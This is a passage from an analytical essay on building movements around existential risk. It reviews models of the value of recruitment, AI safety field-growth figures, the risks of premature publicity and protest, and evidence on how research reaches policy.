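He concluded that young movements should generally prioritize improving inclination over publicity. The reverse holds if the movement's final size is fixed, if nearly everyone who hears of it will join, if inclination is very hard to change, or if early work is much more valuable than late work. Dropping unpopular ideas is one way to improve inclination, but it may also remove what made the movement worth joining.

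Cotton-Barratt roughly estimated this for effective altruism, which he took to have about 3,000 members. He valued each new member at about $300,000 of direct work, and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion of the movement at about $150,000. He said he had more or less invented the inputs, but would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Both figures depend heavily on the small chance that the movement becomes huge. His average forecast for its eventual work was $10 billion a year, but his median was $3 billion, and using the median would cut the value of a new member by more than two-thirds.

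### Whom to recruit, and research as a way of recruiting

In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out an important consideration. Doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value, because larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and additional work on a problem brings diminishing returns. Since people also differ in how much they can contribute, he suggested that a movement might do best to recruit nearly everyone who could contribute a great deal, and few others, so that its members can still coordinate. For some problems this could mean quite a small community.

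If 500 researchers each spend an hour a year keeping up with one more colleague, that takes 500 hours of the field's time, more than a quarter of one person's working year. A strong researcher's work is easily worth that time, but a marginal researcher's may not be. This weakens the case for recruiting researchers broadly more than the case for recruiting voters or donors, who need little of anyone's time.

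Doing research can itself draw people into a movement, because direct work shows that members take their cause seriously and that newcomers can do something useful. Cotton-Barratt thought this mattered especially for existential risk, where a lack of credible direct work was holding back interest, whereas donors could already see that some ways of reducing poverty worked. One of the best ways to build the existential-risk movement was therefore to do research that clearly helped and to set an agenda for more. He advised choosing work that demonstrated a credible way of helping, even if other work would have a larger immediate effect.

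Ord similarly thought that early research could give the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers, and that supporters would lose interest if all the work stayed abstract for too long. So some research also builds the movement. But the research that attracts the most people may not be the best at answering an open question. For example, a study showing that a proposed policy is useless may be very valuable without attracting anyone.

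Both men were writing about a field that had little work to show newcomers. As credible work accumulates, each new paper probably does less to make the subject respectable, and its value depends more on its findings.

### The Sempere and Trammell model

Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of one more recruit but did not address how a movement should divide its resources over time. Sempere and Trammell (2021) addressed that question in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. In their model, a movement can spend its money on direct work or recruitment, or invest it. Its members can do direct work, recruit, or earn to give, meaning they take ordinary jobs and donate.

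A draft by Sempere (2021), *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, gives the equations of an earlier version. Write *K* for money and *L* for the number of members. Spending on direct work is *k*₁ and on recruitment *k*₂, and the shares of members doing each are *l*₁ and *l*₂. If wages and the difficulty of recruiting stay constant, the equations are

d*K*/d*t* = *r*₁*K* − *k*₁ − *k*₂ + *wL*(1 − *l*₁ − *l*₂)

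d*L*/d*t* = *r*₂*L* + *β*[*k*₂^*λ* (*l*₂*L*)^(1−*λ*)]^*ε*.

Money grows at the rate of return *r*₁, falls with spending, and rises with donations from members who earn a wage *w*. Without recruitment, membership changes at the rate *r*₂, which is negative if more people leave or die than join. The last term is recruitment, which needs both money and labour. *β* measures how easy recruiting is, *λ* how much it depends on money, and *ε* how quickly its returns diminish.

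The movement chooses its spending and its division of labour to maximise the total value of its direct work over all future time,

∫ e^(−*δt*) *D*^(1−*η*)/(1 − *η*) d*t*.

Here *D* is the amount of direct work, which also needs money and labour. A higher *η* means additional direct work loses value faster. The discount rate *δ* covers any preference for earlier benefits and the yearly risk that a catastrophe or a loss of funds ends the effort.

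In the draft's long-run result, with constant wages and productivity, the share of labour that goes to recruitment shrinks towards zero if (*r*₁ − *δ*)/*η* is larger than *r*₂, the rate at which membership would grow by itself. If *r*₂ is larger, the share that goes to direct work shrinks towards zero instead. With a 6 per cent return on money (*r*₁), a discount rate (*δ*) of 0.5 per cent and *η* = 1.1, this happens only if membership would grow by more than 5 per cent a year by itself. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that *r*₂ is negative, which favours direct work.

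Sempere also hypothesised that if money earns 6 per cent when invested and 10 per cent when spent on recruitment, a movement in its early years should spend more on recruitment until that return falls to just above 6 per cent. A poor movement that cannot borrow may have to put nearly all its money into growth at first.

The later model reaches a different result for a "patient" movement, meaning one with *δ* < *r* − *γη*, where *r* is the return on money and *γ* the growth rate of productivity. With *r* at 6 per cent, *γ* at 2 per cent and *η* at 1.1, the limit on *δ* is 3.8 per cent a year. In the long run such a movement stops growing, and the shares of its members doing recruitment and direct work become constant. Spending on both activities keeps rising, but at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. Sempere and Trammell call the case where it goes to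 recruitment "Ponzi-esque". In that case the movement has plenty of money but few people, and the best way to get more direct workers is to pay for recruiting.

Whether growth stops depends on an assumption about recruitment. In the discussion under the article, Sempere explained this with a simpler equation,

d*L*/d*t* = −*dL* + *f*(*L*, *K*),

where *d* is the share of members lost each year and *f* is the number recruited. If *f* is the logarithm of *L* however much money is available, a movement that loses 5 per cent of its members a year levels off at a size of about 90, in arbitrary units. At 10 per cent it levels off at about 36. Halving the loss of members therefore makes the final movement two and a half times as large, so keeping people can be as useful as finding them. If recruitment instead grows with the square root of *L* × *K*, the ceiling rises in proportion to money, and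 a rich movement can keep growing. Sempere thought that evidence from past movements could overturn the result that growth stops.

The model accounts for members drifting away but not for money being lost in the same way. A commenter objected that donors leave too, which would lower the effective return on money and make it harder for a movement to count as patient.

The model omits two things that matter most for existential risk: research that makes later work more effective, and the possibility that the movement lowers *δ* by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Sempere and Trammell acknowledge both omissions. The model's division between recruitment and direct work is therefore not a division between recruitment and basic research. Its main results also describe the very long run, and a movement that expects the danger within a few decades may never reach that stage.

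Sempere (2020), in *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers*, came closer to the question. One part of this unfinished draft leaves out recruitment and assumes that research adds to knowledge, with diminishing returns, and that knowledge multiplies the value of direct spending. With Sempere's assumed values, the movement spends $2.78 on direct work for each dollar of research, so research gets about 26 per cent of the total. He warned that this share depends heavily on how fast the returns to research diminish, and would change once the model included recruitment. Another part models recruitment without research. Sempere concluded that researchers and direct workers together shrink towards zero as a share of the movement, but the section meant to combine the two parts is blank, so the draft does not support his conclusion about researchers.

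### A hundred hours for one

Ord made a much bolder estimate than any of these. He wrote that an extra hour of early movement-building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. He expected the movement to grow by double-digit percentages until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest. He also thought that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, because the median dates in a survey of experts were 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI.

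These figures allow a rough test. Suppose an hour of recruiting initially brings in one extra hour of labour, which then grows at the same rate as the movement until people need it.

| Yearly growth | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 hours | 3.4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 10% | 2.6 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours |
| 15% | 4.0 hours | 33 hours | 133 hours |
| 20% | 6.2 hours | 95 hours | 591 hours |

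A hundredfold return needs growth of about 20 per cent a year for 25 years, or 14 per cent for 35. Few movements grow that fast for that long. Sempere's examples of rapid growth were early Christianity, the Latter-day Saints and several political movements, which he estimated, without data, grew by 2 to 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, an hour of movement-building would return 11 to 28 hours over Ord's period of 25 to 35 years.

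A movement can grow much faster while it is small, but then it reaches its ceiling sooner. At 20 per cent a year, a movement of 10,000 people reaches a ceiling of 100,000 in under 13 years. After that, an early hour of movement-building has only brought growth forward, and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a better estimate of its value. In his example, a recruit is worth 25 years of work. If a year of recruiting brings in three people and half would have joined anyway, it yields 1.5 × 25 = 37.5 years of work, or only about 4 with his largest discount.

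Recruitment could also multiply labour about a hundredfold. In the recruitment example, one year of recruiting led to 2.5 years of research. If those recruits had spent that time recruiting instead, with the same success, the next wave would have supplied 6.25 years of labour. The fifth wave would supply 2.5⁵, or about 98, years. If each wave takes five years, this would take about 25 years. But at the less favourable figure of 0.75 years of labour per year of recruiting, each wave is smaller than the last, and the fifth supplies less than three months.

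Ord's guess is therefore possible but optimistic. It requires decades of fast growth and a high limit on the movement's size, and most of the new labour must go back into recruiting until near the end. By 2026, twelve of his 25 to 35 years had passed. If the dates are still right, the movement must grow by 21 to 39 per cent a year for an hour of recruiting in 2026 to return a hundred hours in time.

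### Measured returns

Existing measurements come mainly from AI safety, and most count people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, including 300 in technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, including governance and advocacy. These figures are based on staff estimates for each organisation that the author identified as making a significant contribution.

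The totals imply growth of about 40 per cent a year, with technical research growing by 26 per cent and other work by 71 per cent. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects others' estimates, gives lower rates since 2020, 21 per cent for technical work and 30 per cent for the rest. The rates evidently depend heavily on the starting year and on which organisations are counted. A commenter on the 2025 count thought it probably missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add those the commenter had named.

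Even an accurate count would not show what recruitment achieved, because some people would have entered the field without any course, fellowship or talk. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public interest in AI rose sharply during the same years. According to Cotton-Barratt, outside causes of this kind make an extra recruit worth less than his formula suggests.

Figures for individual training programmes come closer to the recruitment example. *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37 per cent of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, went on to work in the field full-time. It also puts the cost per career change at $5,000 to $40,000. The lower end is for programmes such as ARENA, a technical course that gives each participant less individual support, and the upper end is for MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers. These numbers are second-hand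 and useful mainly as rough estimates.

The 37 per cent is well above the 13 per cent needed in the recruitment example, but the two figures measure different things. Full-time work in AI safety includes jobs outside research, and people who apply for a course on AI safety are unusually likely to enter the field anyway. If half of those who changed careers would have done so without the programme, the cost of each additional person doubles, to between $10,000 and $80,000. If nine in ten would have, the cost is between $50,000 and $400,000.

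A comparison group would help narrow this range. A programme could follow the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected, or choose among borderline applicants by lot and compare those admitted with those rejected. Both methods would still leave some uncertainty, because a rejected applicant may join another programme, and a graduate may take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled.

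Training a recruit is only part of the cost of their research, because they also need a salary. At $100,000 a year, five years of research cost $500,000, far more than the training. A training programme therefore helps a lot when a field has money to spare but few good applicants, while a field that already turns good applicants away for lack of money gains more from funding posts.

### Where the multiplication stops

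New researchers need supervisors. If a field has 50 experienced researchers and each can train two newcomers a year, it can absorb 100. If recruiters find 300 suitable people, the field still gains only 100 researchers that year, and hiring another recruiter wouldn't change that. Flynn saw a similar limit in AI policy in 2017, when too few people could turn vague problems into tasks that newcomers could do. More supervisors would raise the limit, and a field gets them by keeping its current researchers until they are experienced enough to train others.

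Jobs can run out in the same way. If their number is fixed, a new researcher displaces someone else, and the field gains only the difference in their output. A recruit who is 10 per cent more productive than the person they displace adds half a year of research over five years. The field may also be short of people other than researchers. *Field Building Analysis* describes the training of newcomers as geared too much towards researchers, in which case the next recruit should perhaps be a manager or an organiser.

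The return also falls as the movement approaches its final size. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a recruit who joins when the movement has 10,000 of its eventual 100,000 members is worth about 25 years of work. At 90,000 members, if the movement still gains 10 members a day, a recruit is worth less than 3 years. A movement's members may not know that it is near its final size, because slower growth could also mean that its recruiters have become less effective.

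Finally, recruits may do nothing but recruit. In the example with five waves, no research gets done until people stop recruiting. If a legislature takes up the subject after the second wave, the movement has six times its original labour but no findings to offer. Each wave also learns mainly how to recruit, and may have few people left who could train researchers or judge their work.

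## How early movement-building can harm the cause

Early recruiters who fail mostly waste their own time, but those who succeed can leave a cause worse off than if they had never started. They may lose the public's trust, antagonise the specialists whose help they need, spread a crude version of their ideas, or commit thousands of supporters to a demand that proves mistaken. Researchers who later learn which policies would help must then deal with a sceptical public and a movement committed to the wrong demand.

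### Failed predictions of doom

Bostrom thought that doomsayers cause needless fear and, worse, make people less willing to respond to warnings. Most doomsayers have not based their claims on science, but Bostrom thought that keeping to scientific claims would not be enough to protect a movement from this mistake, because scientists can be overconfident too. He suggested as possible examples the predictions made in the early 1970s by Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who forecast mass famine, and the Club of Rome, an international group that warned of the limits to economic growth.

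One false alarm can destroy a lot of trust. Suppose officials think a group of forecasters is as likely to be competent as not. When competent forecasters predict a disaster within ten years, it happens 80 per cent of the time, and when incompetent ones do, it happens 10 per cent of the time. The officials should give the group's first prediction a 45 per cent chance of coming true. If ten years pass without the disaster, the chance that the group is competent falls from 50 to 18 per cent, and the officials should give its next prediction only a 23 per cent chance. If they can't tell this group from others who warn of extinction, careful researchers lose the same amount of trust.

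People who warn of extinction also cannot build a record of successes. If they are right, nobody survives to confirm it, and if others heed the warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Bostrom offered no evidence that the forecasts of the 1970s made anyone less willing to listen later, so his warning rests on its plausibility. It also applies more to confident predictions than to warnings in general. A 10 per cent risk of extinction over a century is roughly a 1 per cent risk per decade, so a decade without a catastrophe is hardly evidence against it. Bostrom also did not want people to stay silent until they had proof. He thought it would be a mistake to attend only to the smaller risks that are easy to measure. He thought the subject seemed silly partly because it had no tradition of serious scholars and respected institutions, which early research could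 help to build.

### Hostility from neighbouring experts

A young field may lose the specialists it most needs to recruit. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such patterns in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which contains short histories of research fields and advocacy movements. He found that the obvious ways of building a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew very slowly.

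Cryonics preserves people at low temperature when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2017 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Advocates had promoted molecular nanotechnology since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest. When the American government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

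Muehlhauser saw a similar sequence in both histories. The advocates wrote for a wide popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they won a lot of media coverage. This irritated scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other, who saw an idea without scientific backing get more attention than their own work. Some also wrongly suspected that it was getting a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of those fields, and the scientists then worked to keep the advocates out.

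By one cryonicist's account, the cryobiologists' campaign was severe. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies changed the bylaws to block new members who practised cryonics, and passed over existing ones for promotion or asked them to resign. The cryobiologists also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warned that this account might be biased.

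He was very uncertain whether the quarrels much affected either field's growth. Both fields may have stayed small because scientists doubted that anyone could revive frozen people or build molecular machines. Since both fields rested on doubtful premises, we can't tell from them whether popular outreach would have hurt a field with a sound one. He had also studied these cases less thoroughly than his main case, the rise of bioethics, and called his conclusions rough impressions.

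Other cases in the same collection count against a general rule that science must come before publicity. The economist Friedrich Hayek reached a mass readership in 1945, when *Reader's Digest* published a short version of *The Road to Serfdom*. Two years later he founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, a base for free-market thinkers as they developed their ideas over the following decades. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines*, a 1964 exposé of factory farming, outraged the British public, which led to an official inquiry under a zoology professor.

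The difference may have arisen because animal advocates could get results through public pressure, whereas cryonicists needed cryobiologists' skills, equipment and approval. Work on existential risk is more like cryonics in this way, because virologists and computer scientists have much of the knowledge it needs. Its advocates can still speak to the public early if they don't belittle those scientists or claim more than the technical work supports.

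### Ideas that lose their qualifications

Even careful advocates can't control how others repeat their ideas. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, used "fidelity" to mean how accurately an idea spreads. He compared the problem to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line. An audience may hear a movement's message correctly but miss the reasoning and exceptions that made it sensible.

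His example was earning to give, or working in order to donate. The philosopher William MacAskill had explained the idea in a 15-page paper that addressed complications such as who would otherwise fill the job. When he and others promoted a simpler version in the media, one resulting headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People then told members of the movement that effective altruism meant earning as much as possible and giving it away.

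Vaughan judged methods of communication by how many ideas they can cover, how much detail they allow, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to the audience's reactions. A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four criteria, while a long private conversation does well. Claims can quickly lose their qualifications as people repeat them. If a claim depends on three qualifications, and each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a retelling, all three survive one retelling about half the time and two retellings about a quarter of the time.

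The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* gives fidelity as a reason to prefer personal contact, local groups and detailed research pieces to the mass media. The Centre's staff also aim to inform people who already lean towards the movement's ideas, because the staff find changing attitudes harder than raising awareness.

Vaughan's evidence consists of a few headlines and the misunderstandings he came across. He did not measure how many readers came away with the wrong idea, or compare them with people who had learned about the movement in person. He also granted that the articles probably reached many times more people than the philosophy paper, and that this wider reach sometimes makes the simplification worthwhile.

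The harm from a distorted message depends on what people do with it. A reader who misunderstands earning to give may choose a less suitable career. But if a government hears that a dangerous technology will be very powerful and misses the reasons for restraint, it may try to build that technology first. Distortion can also make a careful forecast look wrong. If a researcher puts the risk of extinction this century at 10 per cent, a newspaper may report that scientists expect the end of the world, and the public will remember the newspaper's version when nothing happens.

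### Commitment to a premature demand

Once a movement campaigns for a particular measure, its members gain reasons to keep campaigning for it. Donors gave money for that purpose, staff have jobs that depend on it, and leaders have defended it in public. Because people who doubt the measure don't join, fewer and fewer of the movement's members would notice a mistake. All this can happen before the measure becomes law, after which reversing it is harder still.

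Suppose that a movement recruits 1,000 supporters for a measure that its leaders are 60 per cent sure would help. If research shows that the measure would do harm, the leaders drop it and 700 supporters leave. Once the answer is known, the movement can therefore expect to have

0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 300 = 720 supporters.

A movement that recruited only 800 people around the danger itself, and kept them all, would have more people ready to support whatever the research recommends. If the leaders are 90 per cent sure, the expected number rises to 930, and recruiting for the measure is better. This assumes that the leaders admit the mistake. If they would keep promoting the measure anyway, there is a 40 per cent chance in the first case that all 1,000 supporters end up working for something harmful.

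Direct evidence of this kind of lock-in is hard to find. The closest case in Muehlhauser's collection is the American conservative legal movement, which he describes mainly using a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Its first public-interest law firms were organised by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention helped their own companies. In 1980, Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the movement's funders, the Scaife Foundation, that criticised this approach and recommended organising by issue, competing in the universities and depending less on business. By the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money to organisations that worked this way. Teles concluded that the change came from new organisations, and that the older ones changed much later, if at all.

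The parallel is loose, because these firms were attached to a way of working rather than to a policy that research had refuted. Their case suggests that existing organisations find it hard to change course, but that their funders can correct a mistake by paying for new ones, which took about a decade here. That correction would be harder for a movement that depends on thousands of small donors, who can't agree on a new strategy as easily as a few foundations can.

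Opponents can become committed too. If one political party adopts the demand, the other may turn against the whole subject. People often raise this fear in debates over AI.

### Experiments on protest

Campaigners who want attention may be tempted by dramatic protest. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how such protest affects public support. Three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to Dolan (2020) in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The researchers recruited them across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

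Participants learned about protests for causes such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some protesters acted moderately, while others blocked roads or damaged property. In all six experiments, participants supported movements less when they used the more extreme actions, and in five they also supported the movement's central cause less. Participants' prior political views made little difference. The likely reason, based on the last three experiments, is that people saw the extreme actions as immoral, which made them feel less emotional connection to the protesters and then identify with them less.

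Activists seem to expect extreme action to increase popular support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, respondents generally held this belief, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take such action.

Two of the same researchers then found that extreme action can help other groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran experiments on animal rights, with 1,116 people, and climate change, with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups. The first had a moderate or radical agenda and used moderate or radical tactics. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails over meat lorries. The second group was always the same moderate one.

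| What participants rated | Scale | After the first group used moderate tactics | After it used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the first animal-rights group | 7 points | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate animal-rights group | 7 points | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group | 100 points | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group | 100 points | 48.88 | 53.13 |

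The two papers are consistent because they measured support for different groups. People who dislike activists for throwing stones may find a group that petitions for the same cause more reasonable by comparison. In the animal-rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

Simpson and colleagues warned that their design favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time in between, people might have distinguished the groups less clearly. Opponents of a movement also try to link moderates with radicals, which could reverse the effect. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments can't show whether a moderate group does better beside a radical one than it would alone. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two similar experiments.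 Radical protest raised support for the moderates in a British case about university catering, while in an American case about fracking it lowered support for the radicals.

The findings still differ on support for the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues found that the cause usually lost support, but Simpson and colleagues found no such loss on wider questions about animal welfare and climate policy. Perhaps reading about a moderate group gave Simpson's participants another way to think about the cause. If so, the risk is greatest for a young movement with only one well-known group, because the public has no other group to associate with the cause.

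A radical agenda had different effects from radical tactics. In the animal-rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human use of animals scored 2.53 for support, compared with 4.46 for a group that wanted better conditions on farms. The radical agenda did not significantly raise support for the moderate group. Existential-risk campaigners who are polite but ask for something drastic, such as a halt to a whole technology, could therefore lose support for their own group without helping more moderate groups.

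According to notes on the study titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden objected that these experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in reality the media cover extreme protests far more. Suppose that a quiet march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2 per cent of them, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over 0.5 per cent. The blockade gains 5,000 supporters and the march only 2,000. But the objection works only for protests that win over more people than they put off, because otherwise a larger audience increases the loss of support.

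### The cost of staying silent

If a movement avoids all these risks by saying nothing, others may define the subject first. Muehlhauser's history of bioethics is the best example in his collection. According to the historian Robert Baker, the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's judgment from 1903 until the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Meanwhile, new techniques such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, made the questions urgent.

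Theologians and philosophers began to study medical ethics full-time. When government commissions and courts took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to these new bioethicists, who strongly influenced early laws and rulings that still matter. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required a course in it, and teachers used textbooks by bioethicists. Baker contrasts this with Europe, where medical societies faced the same new techniques but kept speaking about ethics and kept most of their authority. This makes it more likely that the American doctors' silence helped cause their loss of authority, although the two medical systems differed in other ways too.

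The bioethicists gained this influence because they had spent years studying the questions before officials asked. Their success is a reason to speak early, but only a weak reason to demand a particular law before the research is done.

A movement can also organise around a question, for example by asking for public research money or an official inquiry. The outrage over *Animal Machines* led to an inquiry before anyone had settled the details of regulation, and its report recommended rules and an influential list of five freedoms for farm animals. A movement that asks for an inquiry has less to retract if its early beliefs prove wrong, and it gives scientists a reason to join.

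Such requests have drawbacks, because politicians can order an inquiry to avoid acting, and supporters may lose interest in the meantime. The animal advocates also had an easier task, because the suffering that Harrison described could be shown to readers in a way that a small probability of extinction can't. Campaigners who decide that they can't wait can make a later correction easier by saying from the start which findings would lead them to withdraw their demand.

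## How findings reach decisions, and what a movement adds

Even if researchers discover which policy would help, someone must still turn the finding into a specific proposal, get an official who can act on it to consider it, and win a decision. A movement can help more with some of these steps than with others.

### Where a finding can get stuck

If biologists show that a certain kind of experiment could start a pandemic, officials still need a rule they can adopt. Somebody has to work out which experiments the rule covers, who grants permission and what it would cost. Often neither researchers nor civil servants do this work, because universities reward discoveries more than drafting rules, and few civil servants read the journals.

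A proposal competes with hundreds of others for an official's time. If an official takes it up, laboratories may lobby against it, two agencies may fight over who enforces it, or the official may leave. After adoption, the enforcing agency may still lack inspectors.

The chances of getting past each obstacle multiply. If a finding has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a proposal, the proposal has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a willing official, and that official has a 50 per cent chance of getting it adopted, the finding has a 5 per cent chance of becoming policy. Raising the chance of reaching a willing official by 20 percentage points doubles the overall chance, while the same rise at either of the other steps increases it by 40 per cent. Extra effort therefore tends to help most at the weakest step, if progress is equally hard at each.

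The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why the steps rarely happen in this order. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport in and around the American federal government in the late 1970s, and described three largely separate processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a change in a statistic. Specialists develop proposals, and those that look workable, affordable and acceptable survive. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and organised pressure. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or when political change brings in people who want to act. Someone must then attach a proposal to the problem before officials lose interest.

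On this account, a proposal must be ready before anyone wants it. Suppose a window has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year and stays open for one year, and a sound proposal takes three years to prepare. A group that begins when the window opens will miss it, while one that begins now has a 73 per cent chance of finishing before the first window opens.

Kingdon's account fits existential risk imperfectly. Disasters often make officials notice a problem, but people who warn of extinction must rely on smaller accidents, near misses and argument.

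### What officials do with evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether local politicians in Brazil use research. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their own towns. They could then learn what an earlier study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter did not move at all. They trusted larger studies more, but by less than statistics would justify. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight.

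The second experiment tested whether hearing about research findings changed policy. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. A presenter explained what trials had found about the letters and showed a template. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent.

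The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so a hundred invitations produced about four extra adoptions. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have acted simply because they learned that the letters existed, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well.

American cities often did not act on evidence they had helped to produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run from 2015 to 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes such as a clearer letter to residents. The 67 departments involved had used a tested change in their later communications in only 27 per cent of cases.

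The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes cities adopted. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins (2024) highlights that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes that had appeared to make things worse. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. If it had, staff could keep the new wording the next time they sent it, whereas a new message needed somebody to set up a new routine.

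Cost does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They concluded that the main obstacle was probably organisational inertia. Both academic experts and practitioners had expected evidence to have more influence than it did.

The two studies are compatible. The Brazilian mayors heard about a policy from a presenter at an event run by an association they trusted, and a few more of them then adopted it. In the American cities, often nobody had the job of getting the result adopted after the trial ended. A researcher who wants a finding used might therefore look for an existing form, licence or inspection that could include it. Where none exists, someone has to keep pressing for its adoption after the research ends.

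### What a crowd changes

Neither study involved public pressure. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) estimated the effect of public pressure using the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that opposed the federal government's taxes and spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the movement's first large national rallies on 15 April 2009.

Comparing places with large and small rallies would mislead, because conservative places would have larger crowds and more conservative votes anyway. The researchers instead compared places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where it didn't. Rain cut attendance by about half, and whether it fell that day was a matter of chance once they allowed for how often it rains in each place in April.

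In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, an average of 15 per cent of the population voted Republican, and the share was about one percentage point higher in counties where the rally had stayed dry. If the weather affected the vote only by changing attendance, each extra protester produced about 12 extra Republican votes (plausible range about 4 to 21). The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scored House members on 24 votes in 2010, and members from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from rainy districts.

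The weather didn't depend on voters' existing opinions, so the rallies must have done more than reveal those opinions to politicians. Madestam and colleagues think local activists met at the rallies and then kept organising. Dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rallies. The researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and no other date showed as large a combined effect. They warn that dry weather may also have increased media coverage, in which case the figure of 12 votes per protester is too high.

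The rallies pushed politicians in a general direction that one major party already favoured. The study can't show whether protest helps officials choose a good measure when the choice is technical, or whether it would work for a cause neither party has taken up.

### From reminder letters to existential risk

Reminder letters are cheap, they work within months, and nobody organises to stop them. The Brazilian researchers chose them partly for those reasons, and DellaVigna and colleagues describe the barriers to adoption in the cities they studied as low compared with most settings. By contrast, a limit on dangerous research might cost a powerful industry a great deal, and no trial can test whether it prevents extinction. Information alone would probably do less to get such a limit adopted than it did for the letters in Brazil.

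Some differences point the other way. National governments employ people to follow research, and a danger that a president takes seriously may overcome the inertia that keeps officials from adopting a new letter. Some existential-risk measures also need a single decision by a few leaders rather than separate decisions by hundreds of towns. The percentages from the field studies are therefore a poor basis for forecasting. It seems safer to use their qualitative lessons, that many officials will listen to evidence someone brings them, and that good evidence often goes unused when nobody works to get it adopted.

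The Tea Party study is closer in that its subject was a real political fight. But existential-risk campaigners usually want something more specific than a shift to the left or right, and they start with far fewer people.

### The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear testing combined expert research with a mass movement to address a danger that many people thought could end civilisation. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. People in many countries began to demand an end to testing.

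Over the next few years, a small group of American experts, including the economist Thomas Schelling, worked out a theory of arms control. They argued that two hostile states could both become safer while keeping their weapons, whereas many earlier thinkers had hoped for disarmament. The danger came from weapons that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack, because their owner had a reason to fire first in a crisis. It seemed to follow that each side should avoid threatening the other's missiles, and perhaps leave its own cities undefended, since a good defence would take away the other side's ability to retaliate. Most senior officers found this odd, according to a passage quoted in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992).

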